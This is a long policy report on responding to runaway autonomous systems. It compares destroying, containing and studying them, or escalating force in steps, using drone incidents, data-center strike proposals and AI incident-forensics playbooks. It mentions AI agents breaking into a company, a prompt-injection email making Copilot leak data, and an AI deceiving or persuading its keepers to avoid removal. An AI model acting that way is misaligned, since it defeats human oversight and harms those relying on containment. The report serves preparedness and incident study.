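# Whether to Use Lethal Force Against Autonomous Systems in a Containment Crisis

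## The crisis, the machines and the meaning of lethal force

A containment crisis is the period in which a machine or program is out of human control, or its owners believe it is, and the authorities must choose how to stop it. In the simplest case, an armed drone stops responding to its operators and flies toward a town. A commander can send a fighter to shoot it down over open country, which ends the danger but probably scatters the evidence of what went wrong. The operators can instead keep trying to restore the link so they can land the drone intact and find the fault, but it flies a few kilometers farther every minute. The drone may also run out of fuel and crash in a field, but nobody can count on that.

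Here, an autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Autonomy alone does not create a containment crisis. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and forensic teams examining the wreckage found a hobbyist's minicomputer and no antenna. Staples (2026) writes in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, drawing on New York Times reporting, that the onboard AI targeted propane tanks, missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. The drone had no link to a human operator, but this was not a containment crisis, because the Russian forces who launched it had sent it to hit a gas station and it tried to.

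Loss of control is the further condition that an AI system acts outside anyone's control, whether because it malfunctions or because it pursues a goal of its own. Writers on AI policy usually reserve the phrase for events much larger than a stray aircraft. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, applies it to general-purpose AI that human oversight fails to constrain, with potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A runaway drone meets neither definition, but it is relevant here because governments have had to decide how to respond to runaway drones, and some have explained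 what they did.

Those drones had mostly lost a radio link. The best-known story of a drone turning on people spread widely in 2023 after a US Air Force official described it, but the service called it a thought experiment, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.

### One vehicle, a fleet, or software on servers

A single vehicle is the easiest target to reason about because its software and its body are in the same place. Destroying the vehicle generally destroys the software too, and the commander can see whether the shot worked.

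A fleet that runs on common software is harder to deal with than a single machine, because a fault in one vehicle is probably present in all of them, and shooting down the nearest one leaves the others unchanged. Recovering one intact is worth more to investigators than recovering a lone machine, because it may let them explain the behavior of all the others. Vehicles can also fail together for reasons other than software. On June 4, 2026, Ukraine lost contact with four naval drones at once near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometers from the Romanian coast, and never regained it. Ukraine told Romania's defense ministry that it suspected Russian electronic warfare, Marica (2026) reports in *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*. A commander who sees several machines malfunction together cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is a software fault or electronic interference.

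The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were software running on servers, with no bodies of their own. When such a program stops, its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, remain, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Wrecking a building therefore destroys the machines and any copy of the weights inside it, but leaves copies elsewhere intact. The authorities may not even know which building matters. Gruetzemacher does not assume that a rogue system will depend on identifiable infrastructure. He thinks indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, and most of his worry about harm to bystanders comes from that possibility.

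### Whose machine it is

A government has the most freedom to use force against its own system. On September 13, 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely flown drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed fighter brought it down over a remote area in the north, where it struck a mountainside. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentioned no reports of civilian injuries or damage. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said that the order to bring it down came only after the crew had tried every way to regain control.

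The owner in that case knew what the drone was and what it carried, and could keep trying to restore the link until shortly before the drone reached the border. Shooting it down gave no other country grounds to complain, but letting an armed drone enter a neighboring country unannounced would have.

Owners also destroy machines that have already stopped. White (2026) reports in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that the crew of another Reaper flew it without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing, and that US forces then destroyed it. The grounded aircraft no longer threatened any town, so the motive was probably to keep the wreck out of other hands. The same motive will arise with AI models, whose weights are also worth stealing.

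Shooting down another state's system is also an act toward that state. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. The two countries disagreed about whether it was over Iranian territorial waters or international waters. The crisis went no further, but Popular Science's *What to know about the MQ-9 Reaper* notes that a calm ending was far from clear at the time. The parallel is partial because the Global Hawk had not gone astray, but it shows that the decision to fire involves the owner's likely reaction as well as the machine's behavior.

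An intruding drone sometimes belongs to an ally. An Italian fighter jet based in the Baltic states shot down a drone that had entered Latvia from Belarus, and it turned out to be Ukrainian. Latvia's military thought Russian electronic warfare had very likely sent the drone off course, according to Diena.lt's *Latvija*. The pilot fired over woodland and hurt nobody.

One of the four Ukrainian naval drones drifted into Constanța, Romania's largest port, with nobody controlling it. Neither an operator nor a government could call it off. Ukraine, which owned the drone, could only warn the Romanians, and its navy says it did. *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (MarineLink, 2026) reports that the Romanian authorities cleared the port and that the drone blew up near an oil terminal about four hours after they learned of it, without casualties. The useful options were to move people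 away or to deal with the drone itself. A government facing an AI program that had escaped from its developer would be in much the same position, but it might also have no specific place to evacuate.

These categories assume that somebody knows whose machine it is. Attribution, or establishing who or what caused an attack, often takes longer than the drone's flight. On December 15, 2025, Turkey shot down a drone approaching from the Black Sea after concluding that it was out of control, and the government's statement gave neither its type nor its origin (Arab News, *Turkiye intercepts uncontrolled drone over Black Sea*, 2025). Mistaking a hostile drone for a friendly one can be deadly. Preliminary reports suggested that defenders at the Tower 22 installation may have taken the drone that killed US troops there in January 2024 for an American drone coming home (Baldor and Madhani, *Drone that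 killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, 2024).

### Lethal to whom

"Lethal force" is an awkward term for force against autonomous systems, because in law it concerns people. A Department of Defense (1992) directive, since reissued, defined deadly force as force that a person knows, or should know, creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily harm. A US federal regulation for protective force officers, which FindLaw reproduces, defines it as force that a reasonable person would consider likely to kill or gravely injure, and allows it only in extreme necessity, when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be tried. Neither definition covers force that endangers only a machine. Destroying an empty drone with a missile over a forest is property damage, but doing so over a town may be deadly force because the debris could hit people. Bombing a staffed data center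 kills the people who work there.

This explains why commanders in the drone cases chose so carefully where to bring the drones down. Turkey's ministry said it had brought the drone down in a safe area away from any population, according to AFP's *Turkey says out-of-control drone shot down coming from Black Sea* (2025).

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished between pilotless aircraft and aircraft carrying innocent people in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. A German statute had authorized the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The court held that firing on a plane with innocent people aboard violates the right to life and human dignity. According to its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), a state that kills passengers to save others treats them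 as mere objects of its rescue operation, when it may well be wrong about the facts. Force against a pilotless aircraft raised no such objection, but the court still struck down the whole provision because the constitution gave the federal government no power to use military weapons in that kind of emergency.

The court did not consider data centers, but a technician working in one resembles the passenger more than the hijacker, having done nothing to cause the danger. Anyone who compares a strike on servers to shooting down an empty drone has to account for that technician. Here, "lethal force" against a machine therefore means the use of weapons that could kill people, together with the danger to anyone nearby.

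### Destroying, disabling, isolating, capturing

Officials often say they "stopped" or "neutralized" a system, but these words cover acts with very different results. American law distinguishes between these acts. Section 130i of Title 10 (*Armed Forces*) of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense authorize action against drones that threaten certain military sites in the United States. Personnel may track a drone, warn its operator, disrupt control of it, take control of it, confiscate it, or use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it.

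Destroying a system prevents anyone from putting it back into service, but it often destroys evidence too. Yaylali (2025) reports in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* that the drone Turkey shot down is thought to have broken into very small pieces over a wide area, which complicated the search and the technical examination. Destroying a software system would require destroying every copy of its weights.

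Disabling a system stops it from working without destroying it, for example by stopping a vehicle's engine or cutting a server's power. Disabled machines can remain dangerous. After the drone was shot down in Latvia, the country's specialists still had to make it safe over the following weekend.

Isolating a system cuts it off from whatever it communicates with. A program on servers loses its network connections but may keep running. For vehicles, the effect depends on who is steering. The American statute refers to interfering with the communications "used to control" a drone, which makes sense when a hostile operator is steering it. A machine that directs itself does not need those communications, and jamming it may only remove the last way to call it back. If Ukraine's suspicion is right, jamming set its four naval drones loose.

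Capturing a system means taking possession of it in a condition fit for study, either by seizing its controls or by collecting it once it has come to rest. In two easy cases, drones came down before anyone had to consider firing on them. RMF24's *„Płatowiec” wojsk NATO spadł na Podkarpaciu* reports that an unarmed Norwegian drone on exercise in Poland apparently lost its link and fell in the village of Wydrza without hurting anyone. Military police secured it for inspection and return to its owner. UA.News's *Military drone falls onto private property near Warsaw* reports that a Polish training drone came down on private land after its operators lost contact, and that staff of the institute that owned it came to secure it. These cases are weak evidence about armed machines, but they show that lost contact can end with only minor consequences.

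"Containment" is the most confusing of these terms. Gruetzemacher uses it for any steps that stop an ongoing incident, including cutting off networks and power, and he allows that at the extreme even nuclear weapons might serve. Under his definition, the AI system may survive but doesn't have to. In this report, containment means stopping a system from acting or spreading while leaving it, or a copy of it, intact. Switching off a data center counts if the stored weights remain intact, but destroying the data center counts only if someone has kept a copy. In both usages, neutralization means permanently removing the threat so that containment can end safely. Gruetzemacher insists that neutralization come before containment is lifted, because otherwise the threat would return.

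### Where opinion divides

One view is that the authorities should destroy a system as soon as they know it is out of control, because any delay gives it more time to act. Another is that they should contain the system and study it, because destroying it could prevent them from learning what went wrong, and related systems may have the same fault. A third, intermediate view is that force should increase in steps, from the mildest measure that might work to the most destructive. Gruetzemacher recommends steps of this kind against an AI that is actively working to escape human control, with a higher level of authority approving each one.

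Much of the disagreement is about facts. People differ over how much harm a delay allows, how often study yields anything, and what standoff weapons, those fired from outside the target's reach, can achieve against a vehicle as compared with a program that may have copies elsewhere. The law is also disputed. Rules of engagement tell forces when, against what and with how much force they may act. Under US practice they permit self-defense against a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack), but it is not obvious what would count as intent in a drone with a broken antenna. Another government may mistake the strike for an attack on itself, which raises the risk of escalation, an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope, even if nobody wanted it. Someone must also hold command authority, the legal power to order force and to delegate that power, while the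 facts are still coming in. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, so that person would have little guidance.

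## The case for destroying the system at once

Supporters of destroying a runaway system immediately argue that the authorities can reach it now and may not be able to in an hour. In their view, losing a harmless machine is better than letting a dangerous one kill people, and the machine has no life of its own to weigh against theirs. They add that the machine acts faster than officials can deliberate. All of this may be true of an armed drone a few minutes from a town, but it is much less clear how far it holds for other systems, especially software.

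Few people defend immediate destruction in print as a general rule for systems already out of control. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, told Vox that when such scenarios come up, people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", so the idea evidently has some supporters in conversation. In a 2025 paper, Vermeer assessed several drastic responses to a rogue AI, including shutting down the internet and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to damage electronics, and found significant limitations and risks in every one. The best-developed arguments for striking early come from two proposals about stopping a government or company that is still trying to build a dangerous AI, before anything has escaped.

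### Two proposals for stopping human projects

In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. If a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, kept this position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also argue that governments must be prepared to destroy unregistered data centers even if that risks nuclear war, because they think data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons can.

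A draft treaty published alongside the book puts conditions on this. Under MIRI's *Article XII*, a state may act on credible evidence that anyone, inside the treaty or outside it, is developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. It can range from cyber operations to seizing chips to military attack. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The acting state must also explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text a starting point and says its authors are not policy experts.

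The version of the agreement in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Members would not have to enforce the ban on non-members, but they would have to assist reasonable efforts to enforce it, or at least not impede them.

Yudkowsky has since complained that critics turned his words into a call for nuclear strikes or vigilante attacks. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he rejects both and says a conventional missile would be enough. He wants the kind of force that backs a law, which everyone can predict and therefore avoid. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, he would have diplomats sincerely warn the country that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down.

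Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from rivalry between great powers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage.

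States would watch one another's AI projects closely enough to notice a bid for dominance, and would respond to one in stages. They would begin with covert sabotage and move to open cyberattacks if that failed. Physical strikes on data centers would come next, and in dire circumstances a state might threaten things unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise describes a range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on the infrastructure behind AI training. The hope is that states will rarely have to escalate far, because a government that expects sabotage will not make the bid.

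MAIM is partly a forecast of what frightened governments would do anyway and partly a recommendation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* urges policymakers to implement the strategy. Critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, and Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it lacks a red line as clear as a nuclear attack.

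Both proposals depend on acting early. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the key assumptions are that governments can detect progress toward smarter-than-human AI and can interrupt it early enough to prevent such a system from being built. In a containment crisis, the system already exists and is acting. Deterrence works by frightening people, so it would not stop an uncrewed drone with a software fault. Sanctions and visa bans could help only if an owner were shielding the system. The arguments about urgency and about which mistakes would be worse still apply, at least in part.

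### Whether the window is closing

An attack on a dangerous system can only work for a limited time. For vehicles, the limit can be geographic. The fighter that brought down the American Reaper in 2009 had to do so before the drone left Afghan airspace, and waiting for more information would not have extended that deadline. With software, the worry is that a program will gain abilities or spread while officials deliberate.

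Yudkowsky gives the most extreme version of this worry, that a superhuman AI may hide its intentions until it is ready to kill everyone. If so, anyone who waited for conclusive evidence of danger would get it too late to act.

This is a powerful argument against building such a system, but a much weaker argument for firing at one that has already escaped. If the system is superhuman and chose when to act, then by Yudkowsky's own account it is probably too late to stop it. His reasoning also counts against a single strike. He opposes vigilante attacks partly because shutting down one company or data center leaves all the others running, and he concludes that force against superintelligence would have to be reliable and apply everywhere. A missile that destroys one building while the same program runs in another has the same defect (whether strikes on data centers work at all is a separate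 question).

For weaker systems, people who make the closing-window argument have to show that waiting would make the system harder to stop, and sometimes it wouldn't. A drone with a broken radio link may run out of fuel over empty country. They also tend to overlook that officials can use the time to clear a port, warn a neighbor or get a better shot.

Strategists also disagree about the larger version of the claim. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) describes as hype the idea that opportunities for a disarming strike could arise as a rival approaches superintelligence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become more resilient and keep its long-term options open, whatever course AI takes. They are writing about competition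 between states, but resilience would also help in a containment crisis, because a country that can absorb more harm can wait longer before using force.

Hendrycks and Khoja have an answer to Lonergan in their account of how states behave. They say governments will act against projects they perceive as imminent threats to their survival. Leaders may therefore strike because they believe they will soon lose the chance, whether or not they are right. That prediction may well be correct, but it gives a commander no reason to think he is about to lose the chance to stop the particular machine in front of him.

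### Which mistake costs more

The unequal-errors argument can apply even when no one knows whether a system is dangerous, as long as a mistaken delay would be much worse than a mistaken strike. Suppose that a mistaken delay would do a hundred times as much harm as a mistaken strike, and that a strike would reliably prevent the harm from delay. Striking then leads to less expected harm whenever the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds about one percent. A full comparison would also count what officials might learn or prevent by waiting.

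For Yudkowsky and his colleagues, the ratio is far higher than a hundred to one. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats a single superintelligence as being as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, even if only one country outside the treaty creates it. When the possible harm is human extinction, almost any probability of it seems enough to justify destroying the system at once.

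Justifying an immediate strike by the size of the possible harm is a mistake, because the evidence required shrinks toward nothing as the imagined harm grows. Eventually a garbled report about a data center would be enough. Governments receive many bad reports and lose contact with many harmless drones. If they fired whenever the chance of danger was one percent, they could fire at ninety-nine harmless systems for each dangerous one.

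Some mistaken strikes would also be catastrophic. If a government misread the evidence and bombed a data center in a nuclear-armed country, retaliation could kill millions of people for nothing. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would use nuclear weapons first, because it would expect to be destroyed in return, but he would support striking a data center that he thought endangered all life on Earth even if the country threatened to use them. His position is consistent if he is right about the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or doubts that the strike would work, has to give the risk of nuclear war far more weight.

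MIRI's draft article does not let calculation alone decide whether to strike. It requires credible evidence, necessity and proportionality, which should screen out the garbled report, and a council of treaty members would review each action afterward. But every safeguard that applies before a strike takes time, so the more one relies on those safeguards, the less one is defending destruction *at once*. The exception for time-sensitive cases allows a faster strike, but it also brings back the danger of acting on poor evidence.

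The extinction argument is also hard to apply to a machine that has escaped today. Yudkowsky does not think current AIs are deadly on that scale, though he does think they could do enormous damage. He writes that Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could hypothetically have taken down the US power grid if it had run loose or someone had misused it. Such a blackout would be terrible, but it would fall short of extinction, so officials could no longer treat the harm from delay as practically infinite. They would have to estimate that harm, along with the damage their own bombing or shutdowns would do.

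A defender of immediate destruction can reply that the systems to worry about are those that are improving quickly but that force can still stop. For those systems, the argument that time is running out and the argument that waiting too long is a worse mistake than destroying a system needlessly do reinforce each other. But officials would need to know they were dealing with such a system, which is the kind of thing they find out by studying it.

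### The people around the machine

The claim that destroying a machine takes no life is most convincing when the machine is an empty aircraft over empty land. Some philosophers think that advanced AI systems may come to have interests that matter morally. If they are right, those interests would count against destroying a system, but they would hardly justify letting it kill people.

The more serious objection is that attacking a data center could harm the technicians inside and people far away who depend on its services. Such attacks have already occurred. On March 1, 2026, drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, in what UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls the first documented case of deliberate military targeting of commercial data centers.

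MIRI's draft article requires states to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so it does not protect the technicians if the mission cannot succeed without killing them. Supporters of a strike could argue that the technicians would die anyway if the AI killed everyone. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar argument about passengers on a hijacked plane who seemed certain to die, holding that people keep their right to life and dignity however little time they have left. But the court left open what the state might ask of its citizens in an attack that threatened to destroy the political community itself, which is how someone who expects extinction would describe the crisis. In less extreme crises, which are far more likely, the court's reasoning weighs heavily against killing bystanders to destroy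 a machine.

### Whether faster decisions would help

Software can act in seconds, while a government may need hours to gather the right people. MIRI relies on this contrast when it argues that the "scale and speed" of the threat may justify striking in self-defense before an attack. The argument depends on whether human slowness is what would prevent a successful strike.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to a newsletter summary, *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, the suspects at first included China and terrorists, and intelligence agencies concluded that the attacker was autonomous software only a week into the fictional crisis. The participants then turned from retaliation to containment and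 to cooperation with other countries, including rivals. This evidence is weak because the crisis was invented and its designers decided what the players would learn and when. Still, quicker approval for an airstrike would not have helped those players in the first week, when they might have bombed the wrong country. If a program acts in seconds, it will also act faster than aircraft can reach their target.

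The best reply is that governments should deliberate beforehand. They could agree on a line and announce it, so that commanders would only have to decide whether a system had crossed it. Yudkowsky argues for this kind of clarity between states, and he cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite warnings for weakness. The limit on training in MIRI's treaty is such a line, and inspectors could in principle check it.

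A machine that is already loose needs a different line, one that triggers its destruction when crossed. For a drone, this can be a border or the edge of a town. AI programs have no such agreed line, so a commander with standing orders to destroy a runaway program at once would still have to work out during the crisis whether the orders applied.

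## The case for containing the system and studying it

People who would rather contain a runaway system than destroy it point out that officials in a crisis rarely know what they are dealing with. Destroying the system ends the chance to study it, whereas a government that contains it can still destroy it later. Other copies may still be at large, and the right response to them depends on why the first one got loose. If nobody finds that out, the same failure will probably happen again. Hardly anyone defends containment as a general rule for armed machines. The parts of the argument come mostly from people who write about investigating AI incidents, who tend to assume that somebody can stop the system first.

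### What destruction takes away

Supporters of immediate destruction weigh a needless strike against a delay in which the system keeps doing harm. If the authorities can contain the system, delay does much less harm. Supporters then have to show that a strike is better than containment, which is harder than showing that it is better than doing nothing. The authorities can also destroy the system later if containment starts to fail, provided they notice in time.

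How much evidence a strike destroys depends on the system. Investigators can learn something even from a drone that has crashed or blown up. Forensic teams in Zaporizhzhia, for example, could tell from wreckage that a Russian drone had no antenna. For AI software, the developer often keeps a copy of the weights, so the evidence most at risk is the record of what the program was doing. A company blog post, Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm*, warns that this evidence disappears as soon as someone restarts an AI agent (a program that acts through tools such as web browsers), updates its model or clears the text it is working from.

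*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators need logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model wrote down. They also need documentation of the system, a history of changes to it, and details of the tools it used. Bombing a data center could produce close to the worst result for an investigator by destroying all the logs while leaving the weights untouched in another city.

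Containment can also allow irreversible harm. A drone may kill people while the authorities are trying to capture it, and once a system's weights have leaked, nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to choose containment only when containment is likely to hold.

### One system among many

The many-copies argument is stronger, and it applies to software as much as to a fleet of vehicles. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and ending one conversation would not have fixed the others. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

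An intact system helps investigators find and stop others like it. If they know exactly which version of the model was involved, they can link it to other incidents that looked unrelated. They can also test what triggers the behavior and what ends it. This matters most when the software may have left copies elsewhere, as Gruetzemacher fears, because it is hard to search for copies of a program nobody has examined.

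But if the copies are identical, investigators need only one. They could shoot down the drone nearing a town and capture another from the same fleet over farmland. The case for sparing a particular machine is strongest when it differs from the others, perhaps because an intruder has altered it or it holds the only record of what happened. Officials may not know in advance whether a machine is different.

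### Fault, takeover or an aim of its own

A system may run out of control because part of it broke, because an intruder took it over, or because it is pursuing an aim its makers did not intend. Gruetzemacher bases his plan on the difference between accidents and an AI working against its controllers. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs that people install in advance and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. If several AI programs are competing for electricity or money faster than humans can follow, cutting the connection between them should end the problem. He reserves his graduated measures for an AI that opposes its controllers, because it will adapt to whatever they try. If officials mistook such an AI for an accident, they might reset the circuit breaker and let it loose again.

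In a playbook from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide the causes slightly differently, into misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", in which the software fails. In their example of a harmless malfunction, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain rare string of characters. Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions like this would continue even if researchers solved misalignment completely. Better training to fix an AI's goals would therefore be the wrong remedy for some runaway systems.

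Takeovers can be just as hard to diagnose. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data without its user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public record still doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the attacker's commands for its user's or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Engineers would fix those two failures differently, but they couldn't tell from the leaked data which one had occurred.

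The authorities do not have to find the cause before they act. A drone a minute from a town has to come down whether its antenna broke or someone hijacked it. Gruetzemacher himself wants emergency measures to work even when officials are bad at detecting and verifying what is happening. The cause matters more for later decisions, such as whether to ground the rest of the fleet, accuse a foreign government or lift the containment. Those decisions depend on evidence, which can sometimes be preserved even if the machine is destroyed.

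### What the preparedness plans ask for

Stix and colleagues argue that people often cannot foresee a malfunction and learn how to avoid it only after it has happened once. If so, throwing away the evidence from the first incident means waiting for a second to learn how to prevent more. Researchers' and governments' plans differ in how much they emphasize preserving this evidence.

Somani and colleagues at RAND focus mainly on stopping the incident. They want AI developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, set clear rules for escalating a problem, and practice using them. They warn that firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. To help people learn from incidents, they call for more research into containment methods and more information sharing,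 and they ask governments to consider making companies report incidents. They also want protection for employees who raise the alarm. Their main recommendations do not include a duty to keep the system or its logs for investigators. Authorities would still learn of incidents through mandatory reports, but the quality of those reports would depend on the records available.

The Apollo playbook calls for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect, but doesn't try to specify everything they should contain. Its open questions include which minor incidents are likely to warn of worse ones, and what action they should trigger. Apollo Research separately proposes an agency that could demand documents and access to an AI system after a serious incident. If someone had got around the system's safeguards to build a bioweapon, for example, the agency would find out how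 and could then order developers to fix the weakness.

The EU's AI Act has an explicit rule on preserving evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident without delay. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider only has to give notice, so the rule would not prevent an urgent change. The rule also binds companies and would not apply to an air force about to bomb a data center.

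*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum post that its author labels an early-stage proposal, states the priority most directly. It would devote the first six hours to securing logs, recording which versions of the model were involved and pausing access to it where possible. Investigators would write down what the system did separately from what they think it meant. Xiyue worries that the company closest to the evidence has commercial and political reasons to settle quickly on a convenient story, so an independent evaluator should be able to check the company's account. That is a good reason to preserve evidence even when the cause seems obvious.

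Preserving evidence does not guarantee that anyone will study it properly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's brief review was to cover specific questions and was not a full root-cause investigation.

### Seized computers and crashed aircraft

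Computer security teams have long dealt with a smaller version of this problem. When an intruder gets into a company's computer, a careful team disconnects the computer from the network and copies its memory and disk before cleaning it. Wiping it first could hide how the intruder got in and which other computers are affected. An unsigned draft playbook from AI Investigations, last reviewed in June 2026, applies the same order to AI agents. The responder first cuts the agent off from the outside world, then pauses it and saves a snapshot of its state. The responder kills the process or cuts the power only if harm is continuing and nothing else will stop it.

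The comparison works well for the first few minutes but less well once the examination begins. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that traditional incident response depends on software that behaves predictably and on evidence in familiar places, such as logs and disk images. An AI model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day. To reproduce an incident, investigators may therefore need the same version of the model, the same software environment, and the settings that control how random its answers are.

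In an ordinary intrusion case, the intruder is usually a person somewhere else, and the disk being examined does nothing. If the intruder is an AI system still running on the machine under examination, it may be able to change the evidence or mislead the people collecting it.

The best support for the argument from recurrence comes from aviation. After a crash, investigators recover the wreckage and flight recorders because other aircraft of the same type may have the same defect. They also look for causes beyond the machine. One classification scheme that Ezell and colleagues describe traces an accident from the final error back through working conditions and supervision to the organization. AI investigators have much less evidence. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include the logs that would explain what happened.

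But an air accident investigator arrives after the aircraft has stopped moving. Nobody had to keep it flying to preserve the evidence, and the wreckage cannot resist examination. Flight recorders also weaken the case for capture, because engineers design them to survive a crash. If autonomous vehicles and AI agents kept equally durable records elsewhere, a commander could destroy one and lose far less evidence. Current practice falls short of that. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored at all. An investigator could find no record of what an agent did under such an arrangement.

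### When the system is dangerous to hold

Containment is hardest when the system could harm or outwit the people holding it. A captured drone may still have a live warhead, but bomb-disposal crews are trained to deal with explosives. An AI that opposes its keepers poses a different risk, because examiners who study it while it runs have to read what it writes and perhaps answer it. Gruetzemacher expects that such a system might use deception or persuasion to avoid removal. Examiners would have the most to study if they kept it running in isolation, but it would also have the most opportunities to fool them.

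The arithmetic used to argue for striking early also applies to containment. Suppose that an escape would do a hundred times as much harm as the evidence from studying the system could ever prevent, and that destroying the system would have ended the danger. Holding it is then worthwhile only if the chance of escape is below one percent. That may be easy to achieve for a program with little skill at navigating a server, but nobody could honestly promise it for one that is better at hacking than its guards are at security.

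Defenders of containment answer that they can keep a powered-down copy instead of a running one. Weights on a disconnected disk do nothing until someone loads and runs them on a computer. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, takes this approach and would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights. Gruetzemacher's framework also allows this.

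This is a good answer, though it postpones some of the danger. Examiners can inspect weights without running them, but they will probably have to run the system again to find out why it behaved as it did. They can at least choose the time and hardware, start with small tests and stop whenever they like. They may still learn less than they hope because, as Somani and colleagues caution, models may operate differently in testing than in real use. Someone who believes that a single mistake with the system could end in human extinction would never agree to run it, and might reasonably prefer to delete the copy. A thief could also restart the crisis by running the copy.

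The authorities also cannot always get a powered-down copy in time. A drone over a city cannot safely pause in midair, and a program may be shutting down hospitals while engineers are still copying its memory. Under the draft playbook from AI Investigations, responders in that position should photograph the screen if they can, record who made the decision, and then cut the power and accept the loss of evidence.

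## The case for using force in steps

Responders who follow that playbook cut the power only when nothing gentler will stop the harm. Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, proposes that governments follow a similar rule with much larger measures, up to shutting down power supplies and factories. Officials would start with small measures that would do little harm if they turned out to be mistaken. They would need better evidence and approval from someone more senior for each harsher measure.

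Using force in steps is probably common sense for slow-moving problems. It is harder to apply when the system moves faster than officials can, or when nobody knows how dangerous it is.

### Circuit breakers and escalating measures

Gruetzemacher plans a response only for crises in which people can still regain control, even if they suffer enormous losses. In these crises, he would use automatic circuit breakers against accidents and escalating measures against an AI that is resisting its controllers. When control cannot be regained, no response will help, and governments can only prepare beforehand so that fewer crises become unrecoverable.

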